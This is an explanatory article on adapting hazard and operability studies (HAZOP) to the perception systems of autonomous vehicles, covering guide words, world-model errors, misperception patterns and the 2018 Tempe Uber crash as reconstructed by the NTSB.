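# Using HAZOP to find hazards from perception errors in autonomous vehicles

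## What is a HAZOP, and what does an autonomous vehicle's perception system produce?

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured review of a design by a small team. The team takes the design one part at a time and applies short prompts, called guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to what that part is meant to do. For each departure from this intended behavior, the team records possible causes, likely consequences and any recommended changes. Chemical engineers devised the method for process plants in the 1960s, and engineers in other fields have since used it on railway equipment, software and robots.

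Safety engineers have also adapted HAZOP to the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, meaning the sensors and trained networks that estimate what surrounds the car. Molloy and McDermid (2022), at the University of York, proposed one adaptation in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*. Their reason was that the decision-making part of the vehicle has no second source to check the estimate against. If the estimate omits an obstacle, the decision algorithm can steer the car into it even if the algorithm itself has no errors.

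### Origins

In the 1960s ICI, then a large British chemical company, was scaling up its plants quickly, and some went badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls one that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. ICI already used a technique called critical examination to question management decisions. Ken Gee, a production manager, applied it to the design of a new phenol plant, working three days a week for four months, and found many hazards and operating problems that the designers would otherwise have missed. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, reports that Kletz, the ICI safety adviser sometimes credited with inventing HAZOP, regarded Gee's study as the first recognisable HAZOP. Crawley dates the phenol study to 1964 and the first trial of the fully developed method, on a boiler plant, to 1968.

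The British chemical industry published a guide to HAZOP in 1977. Today the reference document is IEC 61882, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), replaced one from 2001. Its worked examples include a train protection system and an emergency plan, so the standard applies HAZOP to more than pipework.

### How a team works through a design

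The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of five to eight people. For a new chemical plant, these could be an independent chairperson who knows the method well, the design, process, electrical and instrument engineers, and the manager who will run the plant. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes, and someone other than the chairperson should take the minutes. Crawley adds that the chairperson should provoke discussion but never supply the answer, even if they have met the same problem on an earlier plant, because doing so demotivates the team. He also warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and that the session should stop when it does.

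The work itself is a loop:

1. The team picks a part of the design, such as one pipe, and the designer explains what it is for and how it should operate. This explanation is the design intent.
2. The team picks a parameter, which is a quantity or piece of information under examination. For a pipe this might be flow, pressure or temperature.
3. It applies a guide word to the parameter. "More" applied to "flow" gives a deviation, the specific departure from intent that the team will now discuss: too much flow.
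4. It looks for causes. If nobody can think of a credible one, the team moves on.
5. It works out the consequences, and asks whether an operator would notice the deviation and whether existing safeguards are enough.
6. If they are not, it records an action and the name of the person responsible.
7. It goes on to the next guide word and, when the words run out, to the next parameter or part.

A HAZOP meeting is for finding problems. The New South Wales Department of Planning advises teams to postpone any solution that isn't obvious, because a long argument about one valve delays the rest of the examination.

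The same guidelines include a fictional refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent, where the team studies the parameter "flow" in the pipe that feeds the distillation column. "More" means too much flow, which a faulty flow controller could cause. The liquid level in the column rises and the temperature falls. The heater compensates up to its limit, after which the liquid floods a connecting line and the column stops working. The team asks for an independent high-flow alarm and assigns the job to the instrument engineer. "No" means an empty pipe, caused by a failed pump or a jammed valve. The column then heats up and its level drops, but the existing temperature control can correct this, so the team asks for no changes. "Reverse" means liquid running back out of the column. It is on the study's list of guide words but has no entry in the minutes, which mostly leave out deviations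 without significant consequences. A team that pursued it would look for causes such as excess pressure in the column, and might ask for a non-return valve.

HAZOP has eleven classical guide words. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives a list adapted from the 2001 edition of the IEC standard, and Molloy and McDermid start from the same eleven.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a chemical plant |
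| --- | --- | --- |
| No (or not) | The intention fails completely | Nothing comes through the pipe |
| More | Too much of a quantity | Pressure above the intended value |
| Less | Too little of a quantity | Pressure below the intended value |
| As well as | The intention, plus something extra | Impurities arrive with the product |
| Part of | Only some of the intention | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
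| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intention | Liquid flows backwards |
| Other than (or instead) | Something quite different takes its place | The wrong liquid arrives |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | A valve opens ten minutes ahead of time |
| Late | Too late by the clock | A valve opens ten minutes behind time |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | Heating starts before the tank fills |
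| After | Too late in the sequence | Stirring starts after the reaction, not ahead of it |

The first seven guide words are the basic set. The other four deal with time and order, which matter little in a plant that runs steadily but a great deal in a batch plant or a computer.

The number of deviations grows quickly. When Guiochet applied guide words to a robot that helps frail patients stand up, a single task with nine conditions and six guide words produced 54 possible deviations. Crawley describes teams that wasted a lot of time applying every word to every parameter, including combinations with no meaning. He recommends drawing up a table of sensible combinations before the meeting. Choosing these combinations takes judgement, and so does adapting the guide words to a new domain. Guiochet notes that no systematic procedure exists for this adaptation, so the result depends on the expertise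 of whoever does it.

### From a camera frame to a world model

Engineers adapted HAZOP from chemical plants to computers fairly easily because they often draw a computer system as a set of data flows. A parameter is then a piece of information instead of a physical quantity such as pressure. In the 1990s, this idea led to SHARD, a HAZOP-based method for software. To apply this approach to a car, a team first has to know what information flows where.

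*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) divides an autonomous system's operation into four steps that repeat continuously: Sense, Understand, Decide and Act. In the Sense step, the system measures properties of its surroundings. In the Understand step, it derives more abstract properties from those measurements. In the paper's example, the system measures air pressure with a barometer and derives altitude from it, correcting for the weather. The sensed and derived properties together form the world model, which is the system's current estimate of its surroundings and its own state. In the Decide step, the system uses this model to choose a course of action. In the Act step, it carries out that action, which changes the situation it will sense next.

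Suppose a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb ahead of the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose driving system is under analysis. Its camera produces a frame, which is only a grid of colour values. The processing steps vary between manufacturers, and some networks perform several at once, but a typical sequence is as follows.

- **Detection.** A convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, picks out regions of the frame that probably contain an object and puts a box around each.
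- **Classification.** A network assigns each box a label, here "pedestrian", usually with a confidence score such as 93%.
- **Tracking.** Software matches the box with boxes from earlier frames, which gives the object a path and a speed. From these, and from the label, the system predicts where the object will go. A wrong label can therefore produce a wrong prediction even when the box is in the right place.
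- **Fusion.** Software combines the camera's result with those of other sensors. Cameras are cheap and give rich detail, but they estimate distance poorly at long range and struggle in low light or strong contrast. Radar measures distance and closing speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The software has to work out which radar echo and which cluster of laser points belong to the box marked "pedestrian".

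The pedestrian is now an entry in the world model, with a type, a position and a velocity. Other entries cover the rest of the traffic, fixed obstacles, the drivable area, speed limits and traffic lights. The model should also cover the vehicle itself, for instance whether its brakes are working. The planner, the part of the driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, uses only these entries. Molloy and McDermid therefore place their analysis at the boundary between Understand and Decide, where an error in the estimate first becomes an input to a decision.

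The world model is compared with ground truth, the actual state of the surroundings and the vehicle. It is a false negative if a pedestrian is on the kerb but missing from the world model, and a false positive if the world model contains a pedestrian when the kerb is empty. Either can do harm. For example, a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist may be hit from behind.

Confidence scores protect against these errors less than their precision suggests. Molloy and McDermid point out that these scores often lack a robust statistical basis, and that networks tend to be overconfident on inputs that were rare in their training data. A score of 93% therefore does not necessarily mean that 93 out of 100 such boxes contain a pedestrian, and the scores are probably least reliable in unusual scenes, where a planner most needs them.

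Some mismatch between the world model and ground truth is normal. The world model is always slightly out of date because signals take time to arrive and be processed, and sensors have limited resolution. Molloy and McDermid use their term "hazardous internal system state" only for a world model that differs *significantly* from ground truth.

### Three driving functions

Much of this work uses three functions as examples. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the vehicle's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the vehicle in the middle of its lane. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent.

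All three are sold in ordinary cars as aids to a driver who must keep watching the road. They are also components of automated lane keeping, which at its higher level of automation allows the driver to attend to something else. Each function needs much the same information in both cases, but only a driver who is watching the road is there to catch an error. Molloy and McDermid leave out the level of automation when they look for possible malfunctions.

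Each function also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. For example, lane centring designed for roads with painted lines is not meant to work on a farm track, so missing a lane marking there may not be a deviation from intent, as it is on a motorway.

### Stating the intent of a learned function

A HAZOP requires someone to be able to say what each part should do. This is easy for the refinery's feed pipe, because the designer chose a flow rate and wrote it down. A perception network contains no such specification. Its developers give it many example images labelled with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers well enough. McDermid and colleagues observe that the objectives of such a system are "not directly defined".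 No line of code defines what counts as a pedestrian, or what the output should be when a tree hides most of the pedestrian.

The training examples alone can't fill this gap because they show the right answer for particular images, but not how large an error is tolerable, how soon an answer must arrive, or which objects matter for driving. The team therefore has to write the design intent separately and check the network against it. Molloy and McDermid state the intent for each function. For adaptive cruise control, the goal is to detect the vehicle ahead and maintain a safe following distance, and for lane centring, it is to detect the lane and keep the vehicle in its centre.

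Goals at that level are enough to start an analysis, but they leave much unspecified. For example, if the parameter is the distance to the vehicle ahead and the guide word is "more", the deviation is a reported distance greater than the real one. Whether an extra half metre counts depends on the speed, the braking distance and the gap the designers wanted, none of which is specified in the network. A plant team can look up the intended flow, but a perception team may find that nobody has yet set the equivalent number. Finding that out is useful, but the quality of the analysis then depends on a statement of intent that the team may have had to write itself.

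### Faults and insufficiencies

Car makers separate two ways in which a function can become dangerous. The first is a fault, where something breaks or malfunctions, such as a camera cable coming loose or a memory chip corrupting a value. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults. The second is an insufficiency, where everything works as built but the result is still not good enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers two kinds of insufficiency. The specification may be inadequate, for example because nobody considered a lorry standing across the road, or the performance may be inadequate, as when a camera network with no faults misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. Its forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), explicitly excluded the faults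 that ISO 26262 covers. A revision of ISO 21448 had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026.

For perception, insufficiencies probably matter more than hardware failures. Molloy and McDermid say camera hardware is now so mature that total failure is rather rare, and they judge from the available data that failures more often occur in interpreting the images. Sensors do still fail intermittently or partially, and software has trouble recognising some of these failures while the car is running.

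A HAZOP team starts with a deviation and then asks what could cause it, so it doesn't have to decide in advance whether it is looking for a failed component or a problem that can occur when every component works. For the deviation "no pedestrian in the world model", a dead camera, a dirty lens and a shortage of night-time training images all belong in the same column of the table. A team that started from a list of components and the ways they break would find the dead camera but could easily miss the shortage of training images, because no component has failed.

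## When does an inaccurate world model become a hazard?

Suppose the pedestrian on the kerb has now stepped into the road but is missing from the world model. The planner's input shows a clear lane, so the planner maintains the vehicle's speed, which would be correct if the lane were clear. This is a hazardous internal system state (HISS), Molloy and McDermid's term for a world model that differs significantly from ground truth.

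A HISS is a possible cause of a vehicle-level hazard. Molloy and McDermid assume that someone has already analysed the whole vehicle and listed its hazards, such as leaving the lane or hitting an object ahead. They then use HAZOP to look for errors in the world model that could lead to those hazards.

### How large is "significant"?

Even the normal delay in a world model can produce a sizeable error. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), a processing delay of a tenth of a second misplaces every stationary object by two metres. But Molloy and McDermid don't give a way to measure an error's significance, and their examples suggest that its size is a poor guide to it. In one picture, a network misses three people at a crossing, one partly behind another pedestrian and two partly behind trees. They argue that the car would still behave safely, because the network found the pedestrian most at risk. In another,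 a Tesla labels the moon as an amber traffic light. That could be dangerous if the car slows down, because drivers behind it would have no reason to expect braking.

Molloy and McDermid conclude that a team needs to know the system's design and the driving situation to judge an error. The following test uses both, although it doesn't come from their paper or from a standard:

*An error is hazardous in a given scenario if the planner's action on the estimated state is unsafe in the real state, while its action on the real state would have been safe.*

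For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs v²/2a, or about 33 metres, to stop. It is approaching a stationary lorry, and its planner starts braking when the estimated distance to the lorry equals the stopping distance plus a 5-metre margin. If the world model overstates the distance by 3 metres, the car stops 2 metres short of the lorry, so the error is harmless. If it overstates the distance by 8 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 6 m/s. The car would have stopped in time with a correct distance, so the 8-metre error is hazardous.

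The condition about the real state keeps planning errors out of the perception analysis. If the planner would have hit the lorry even with a perfect world model, the engineers need to fix the planner.

The test has some weaknesses. The team must decide what "safe" means, including for the traffic behind. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, so if a child runs out too close for any car to stop, a late detection passes even though earlier braking would have made the impact less severe. Comparing the expected harm of the two actions would solve this but takes more work. The test also covers only one decision at a time, while a real planner makes many per second.

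### Where the errors arise

Molloy and McDermid sort the errors by where they arise. A sensor can stop working, degrade or malfunction. They also list five kinds of perception failure, in which the system misinterprets the sensor data, and four kinds of understanding failure, in which it combines pieces of information into a wrong picture of the scene. The bend and map examples in the table are theirs.

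| Failure | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Perception** | | |
| Unrecognised sensor failure | A sensor has a problem that the system doesn't register | Dirt covers part of the lens, and that part of the frame counts as empty road |
| Not detected | The object is in the sensor data, but the network doesn't find it | A pedestrian in dark clothes blends into a hedge |
| Not classified | The network finds an object but can't label it, and the system rejects it | A pedestrian carrying a large board fits no label |
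| Misclassification | The object gets the wrong label | A motionless pedestrian becomes a post |
| Illusion | The system reports an object that doesn't exist, or badly misjudges a real one | A person on a poster becomes a pedestrian |
| **Understanding** | | |
| Unrecognised perception failure | A perception error enters the combined picture unnoticed | The "post" becomes a fixed obstacle that will never step into the road |
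| Conflict between sensors | Two sensors report different things | The camera reports a pedestrian where the radar reports nothing |
| Conflict with an internal law | The perceived scene leads to a movement that breaks a built-in limit | A bend looks gentler than it is |
| Conflict with stored data | The perceived scene disagrees with data on board | The visible road edge doesn't match the map |

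An autonomous vehicle can take a bend too fast if it overestimates the bend's radius. Sideways acceleration is v²/r, where v is the speed and r is the radius, and Molloy and McDermid use a limit of 3 m/s² for normal driving. If the system estimates a radius of 300 metres, it can choose a speed of up to 30 m/s. If the real radius is 200 metres, the acceleration at that speed is 4.5 m/s², which is 50% above the limit.

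When the camera and the radar disagree, one of them may well be right. The danger then lies in the rule the software uses to settle the disagreement, so a team should examine that rule as well as the sensors.

Molloy and McDermid also describe cars that begin a right turn and then cut back to go straight on, because the route planner has overridden the world model. The world model may be accurate in such a case, and under the test above this would be a planning error.

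The world model can also be wrong about the vehicle itself. Suppose the brakes have worn so that they deliver 4 m/s² while the model still contains the original 6 m/s². From 20 m/s the car now needs 50 metres to stop, 17 more than the planner allows for, even if every object outside the car is in the right place in the model. The model can be wrong about the sensors too. If fog has shortened the lidar's range and the system hasn't detected this, a stretch of road that appears empty in the model may be out of range. Molloy and McDermid suggest monitoring the noise in the light that returns to the lidar, since rain and fog change it, and slowing down when the sensor is impaired.

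### Errors that last for several frames

A detector that misses a car in one frame may find it again a tenth of a second later, before the planner has done anything irreversible. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines danger over sequences of frames. It calls a single frame with a wrong output a misperception. A misperception pattern is a condition on a sequence, for example that the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames.

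A *hazardous misperception pattern* consists of a scenario and a misperception pattern. In the scenario, a particular behaviour by the ego vehicle would cause a crash, given how the other road users react. The misperception pattern covers every sequence of errors that would cause this behaviour in that scenario.

Salay and colleagues give the example of a left turn in a country that drives on the right. The ego vehicle waits at an intersection while a car approaches in the oncoming lane, too close to stop. The dangerous behaviour is to start turning. The ego vehicle might do this because its detector misses the oncoming car or because it misjudges the car's position or speed. They say that analysis and experiments can establish exactly which sequences of errors would cause the ego vehicle to start turning.

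In an invented example, the ego vehicle needs 4 seconds to turn across the oncoming lane, and an oncoming car 45 metres away at 15 m/s will arrive in 3 seconds. The camera delivers ten frames per second, and the planner starts the turn once the lane has appeared empty for five frames in a row. The ego vehicle keeps waiting if the detector misses the car in one frame, but pulls out in front of it after five consecutive misses. The hazardous pattern is therefore five consecutive misses while the oncoming car is less than 60 metres away, the distance it covers during the turn.

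Suppose the detector misses oncoming cars in 10% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that any given five frames are all misses is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But the misses could have a lasting cause, such as a type of paint that prevents detection. If one car in ten has this paint and the detector misses those cars in every frame, the chance of five misses is 1 in 10. The average accuracy per frame is 90% in both cases. Salay and colleagues make the same distinction for errors in position. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent, whereas a car with a troublesome reflective surface causes errors in every frame.

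For each hazardous pattern, they split the probability of a crash into three factors:

P(crash with this pattern) = P(scenario) × P(pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

The perception system mainly affects the middle factor. The first factor depends on where and when the car drives, and the last depends on how often the pattern ends in a crash. An error that is common overall can therefore matter less than a rare one that tends to occur during left turns.

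### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the system's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

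| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
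| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, which left plenty of room to stop, but it predicted her path incorrectly. To predict a path, the software combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. For instance, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. As a result, the world model always represented Herzberg as either stationary or moving along a lane, while she was walking steadily across the road.

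The earlier of these errors would have done no harm if the prediction had become correct while the Volvo still had room to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation from these limits and the recorded speeds, the Volvo needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash. At that moment the world model contained a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

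The planner produced a path to the right of the object 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, Herzberg was fully in the Volvo's path and the car could no longer steer around her. Avoiding her now required harder braking than the system allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During the delay, the system held back its braking while it checked the hazard, and it didn't alert the operator. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision. The design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the Volvo hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

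Molloy and McDermid cite this crash as an example of late identification, and incorrectly say that the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its classification at 1.2 seconds was "bicycle". The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, also reports both points. At 1.2 seconds, the system recognised that a collision was imminent.

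Given the NTSB's account, a HAZOP team would have reason to recommend changing the rule that discarded earlier positions and adding jaywalking to the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. If the problem were late identification, the obvious remedy would be a faster pedestrian classifier. After the crash, Uber changed the rule and added jaywalking as a possible goal. It then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is Uber's own, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed because the new version included other changes too.

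The result of applying the test to this crash depends on whether the world model includes predicted paths. If it does, the error was hazardous, because a planner that had the correct path 5.6 seconds before impact could have stopped comfortably. If prediction belongs to the planner, the answer is less certain. The software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, but if it had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might have used her measured movement to predict that she would cross. From 1.2 seconds before impact, the world model was accurate enough to justify braking, but the decision rules delayed it. A HAZOP limited to perception could find that the software discarded her earlier positions, but it would probably miss the braking delay.

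The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was visually distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It judged that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The one-second delay made sense only if the operator was paying attention, but Uber had no check on her attention that could warn her in time. A wrong assumption about her attention resembles an error about the vehicle's own state, if the operator counts as part of the vehicle's safety equipment. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

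### What happens when the planner changes?

One objection to the test is that its result depends on the planner. In the lorry example, a 3-metre error was harmless because the planner kept a 5-metre margin. If engineers later reduce the margin to 2 metres for a smoother ride, the same error causes a collision at about 3.5 m/s, even though the perception system hasn't changed. Molloy and McDermid note that manufacturers send software updates to cars remotely, so a car's behaviour can change overnight. A HAZOP table that records an error as harmless could then become wrong without anyone noticing.

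An update can also make an error less harmful. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to soften an impact, and let the braking force build up four times as fast. By another rough calculation, if a car with these changes had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have reached Herzberg's position at about 23 mph instead of 39.

Whether a perception error is hazardous depends on the planner, even when an evaluation ignores the planner. Standard accuracy scores for object detectors count every departure from ground truth as an error, whether or not it affects how the vehicle drives. These scores stay the same after a planner update because they don't measure danger.

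Planner-aware metrics instead count errors according to their effect on driving. Salay and colleagues propose a "risk-aware performance metric". Testers collect frames from one scenario under one condition, such as left turns in rain, and calculate the share in which the detector's output fits a frame-level error from a hazardous pattern, ignoring harmless errors. To check whether a pattern is dangerous, Salay and colleagues suggest inserting the errors into simulated drives and counting the crashes. Engineers could repeat these simulations for each new planner. This answers the objection only if they do so, and a HAZOP table should therefore state which version of the planner it assumes.

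Defining the patterns broadly from the start takes less work. Salay and colleagues point out that including some harmless errors in a pattern poses no safety risk, although it makes the estimated crash rate higher than necessary. A team that uses broad patterns may therefore reject a detector that is good enough, but the patterns should remain valid through small planner updates.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes ten experiments with a mathematical model of whether a car recovers from a perception error. In the model, the perception system may overlook a hazard at first and detect it after a short delay. The driving policy, which decides how the car responds, may then fail to recover. An accident occurs only if both fail in the same hazardous situation. Perception failures were rare, so a less reliable response to late detection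 had a limited effect on safety.

That result is less reassuring for errors that recur in a particular scenario. Uber's software never assigned the goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. A perception failure can be rare across all driving and still be common in the situation where the planner has the least time to recover. An average over all driving is therefore a poor basis for judging an error. The metric of Salay and colleagues is a better one because it treats each scenario separately.

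## What does each guide word mean for a learned perception component?

Software engineers shortened the classical list of guide words long before anyone tried it on autonomous vehicles. One short version is SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which came from the University of York. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, describes how it works. The analyst takes each flow of information between two parts of a system and considers six ways it can fail:

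- omission: the information doesn't arrive
- commission: information arrives when there should be none
- early: it arrives too soon
- late: it arrives too late
- a detectably wrong value, such as a road speed of 900 mph
- an undetectably wrong value, such as 45 mph when the car is doing 60

Pumfrey originally planned to refine these six into more precise prompts for each type of data. A team of five tried the refined prompts on part of an aircraft's electronics. They analysed only seven information flows in two days, but they confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had left out. Unclear drawings and unanswered questions caused much of the delay, but the team also spent a long time revising the refined prompts. They said they would have preferred the basic six. They expected the traditional HAZOP list to be less relevant and more work to use, though they didn't try it in the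 study.

Molloy and McDermid instead returned to the eleven classical guide words. They argue that SHARD suits simple flows, such as a single number, whereas camera images are rich and complex. McDermid knew SHARD's shorter list well, as he had co-authored a 1995 paper on HAZOP for computer-based systems with Pumfrey and others.

Their reason is only partly convincing. Pumfrey's early prompts covered records and arrays as well as single numbers, and he advises analysts to split a record into its items when the receiving software uses them for different purposes. An entry in the world model is a record of this kind. But his early prompts for a wrong value in a record or array were only "incorrect" and "inconsistent". Those two prompts wouldn't help a team much with a scene of thirty road users, where the software could miss one, count another twice and mislabel a third, so a longer list is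 more useful there.

### The ten guide words

Molloy and McDermid dropped "before" and "after" from the eleven classical guide words and added "intermittent", for an object that the system identifies, misses and then identifies again. They concede that "intermittent" could be a special case of "no", but they made it a separate guide word so that teams would think about it.

Many of the deviations come from a few processing steps. A typical detector proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a confidence score, and the software discards those scoring below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections of posters and reflections, but also more detections of pedestrians who are hard to see.

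The software then removes duplicates. It measures the overlap of two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the overlap is above a set limit, it deletes the box with the lower score. Suppose two pedestrians stand close together, and their boxes are equally tall, 50 pixels wide and offset sideways by 15 pixels. The boxes share a strip 35 pixels wide and cover 65 pixels, so the overlap is 35/65, or 54%. With a limit of 50%, the software deletes one pedestrian's box. With a limit of 60%, it keeps both, but it would also keep two boxes with the same overlap around a single pedestrian and count that person twice.

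A tracker often waits for several detections before it adds an object to the world model. If it needs three in a row at ten frames per second, it adds the object 0.2 seconds after the first detection, and a car at 20 m/s covers 4 metres in that time. Under this rule, intermittent detections can keep a pedestrian out of the world model altogether, for example if the detector repeatedly finds them in two frames and misses them in the next.

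The interpretations in the table and the examples for "more", "other than" and "reverse" come from Molloy and McDermid. The other examples, the mechanisms and the measurements are illustrations based on general engineering knowledge.

| Guide word | Interpretation | Road example | Possible mechanism | Measurement that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | The system misses a relevant element (false negative) | A pedestrian in the road is absent from the world model | Dark clothes keep the score below the confidence threshold | Share of real pedestrians missed, by distance and lighting |
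| More | It reports more elements than are relevant (several false positives) | Reflections in a glass building become extra objects | The software keeps boxes around reflections, or duplicate boxes | Reported number of objects minus the real number |
| Less | It reports fewer elements than are relevant (several false negatives) | A group of five cyclists becomes three | Duplicate removal deletes the boxes of neighbouring cyclists | The same difference in counts, in dense traffic |
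| As well as | It reports an element that isn't there (false positive) | A shadow under a bridge becomes an obstacle | The shadow resembles objects in the training images | False alarms per hour on clear roads |
| Part of | It misses an element that is there (false negative) | The world model contains a car but not its trailer | Another vehicle hides the trailer, or few training images show one | Share of each real object that its box covers |
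| Other than | It gives an element the wrong class | A pedestrian becomes a static object | The pedestrian stands still among posts | Table of real classes against reported classes |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | A pedestrian walking towards the car appears to be walking away | Position errors exceed the movement between frames | Share of moving objects with the wrong direction |
| Early | It identifies an object earlier than safe behaviour requires, which may trigger an unnecessary response | The car brakes for a distant pedestrian who will soon have left the road | The tracker accepts a single long-range detection | Distance at which braking starts, compared with the distance needed |
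| Late | It identifies an object later than safe behaviour requires | A cyclist enters the world model when the car can no longer stop | Processing delay, plus the wait for repeated detections | Time from coming into view to entering the world model |
| Intermittent | An element is present in some images but not others, or its class changes | A motorcycle ahead flickers in and out | The score hovers around the threshold, and the tracker loses the object | Gaps and class changes per tracked object |

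These definitions mostly describe objects that are present or absent. But in Molloy and McDermid's worked examples, "more" and "less" often refer to quantities, such as a reported distance greater than the real one, so a team needs both meanings.

The meaning of "reverse" also depends on the parameter. If a forward-facing radar reports a negative distance, the vehicle ahead would have to be inside or behind the ego vehicle. Molloy and McDermid point out that a simple logic check can reject such a value. They cite a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to "impossible" values.

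A wrong direction of travel is harder to catch because both directions are possible. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, and each estimate of their position has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the tracker compares positions a tenth of a second apart, the pedestrian has moved 0.14 metres, but the error in the measured movement has a standard deviation of 0.28 metres (0.2 × √2). If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the measured direction is wrong about 31% of the time. Comparing positions one second apart almost never gives the wrong direction, but the car has to wait a second for the estimate.

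"Early" and "late" are relative to safe behaviour, so the same detection can be late at 70 mph but in time at 20 mph. "Early" probably doesn't describe a perception error. If the car brakes needlessly for a real pedestrian whose position is correct in the world model, the fault is in the planner. A system that accepts weak evidence can detect objects early, but the danger then is that the object doesn't exist.

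Molloy and McDermid apply "late" inconsistently. They use the Tempe crash as an example of late identification, but their worked examples apply "late" only to the brake command and the collision warning. The causes they list there are wrong distances, speeds and accelerations. They don't list an object entering the world model late, so a team that copied these examples could miss it. The team should also apply "late" to the detection itself.

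### Three hard cases

Molloy and McDermid use the picture of three missed people at a crossing to illustrate "no", but say it is also an example of "part of". Both labels fit their definitions, which treat "no" and "part of" as false negatives. Their lane-centring example suggests a more useful distinction, because there "part of" means that the system recognises only some of the road surface as drivable. If "part of" always meant that an element was detected incompletely, a pedestrian the network misses would be a "no", and a pedestrian whose bounding box covers only the visible upper half would be a "part of".

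The incomplete box can be dangerous in a different way from a missing one. Some software estimates distance from a single camera by assuming that the bottom of the box is where the pedestrian's feet touch the road. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, and a parked car hides the lowest 0.7 metres of a pedestrian. The estimated distance is then

estimated distance = real distance × camera height / (camera height − hidden height)

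which is twice the real distance. A pedestrian 20 metres away appears to be 40 metres away. The car in the earlier lorry example starts braking at an estimated 38 metres and needs 33 metres to stop. If the pedestrian's legs stay hidden, it starts braking when the real distance is only 19 metres. Lidar could correct the error, but a team that recorded only "pedestrian detected" would have no reason to check the distance.

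A Tesla labelled the moon as an amber traffic light, an error that is harder to classify. Molloy and McDermid call it "incorrect", which isn't one of their ten guide words, although they describe "other than" as similar. "Other than" fits if the moon is treated as an object with the wrong label. But the moon doesn't belong in a world model for driving, so the Tesla also detected a traffic light that doesn't exist, which fits "as well as".

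The choice of guide word affects which test would reveal the problem. People who label driving images mark road users and traffic lights but probably not the moon, so the error would appear in a count of false alarms but not in a table of real classes against reported ones. The choice could also affect the remedy. A team that chose "other than" would focus on the classifier, whereas a team that chose "as well as" might compare the light with a map or check how its image changes as the car moves. When a car drives 20 metres towards a traffic light 60 metres away, the light's image grows by half, while the moon's stays the same size.

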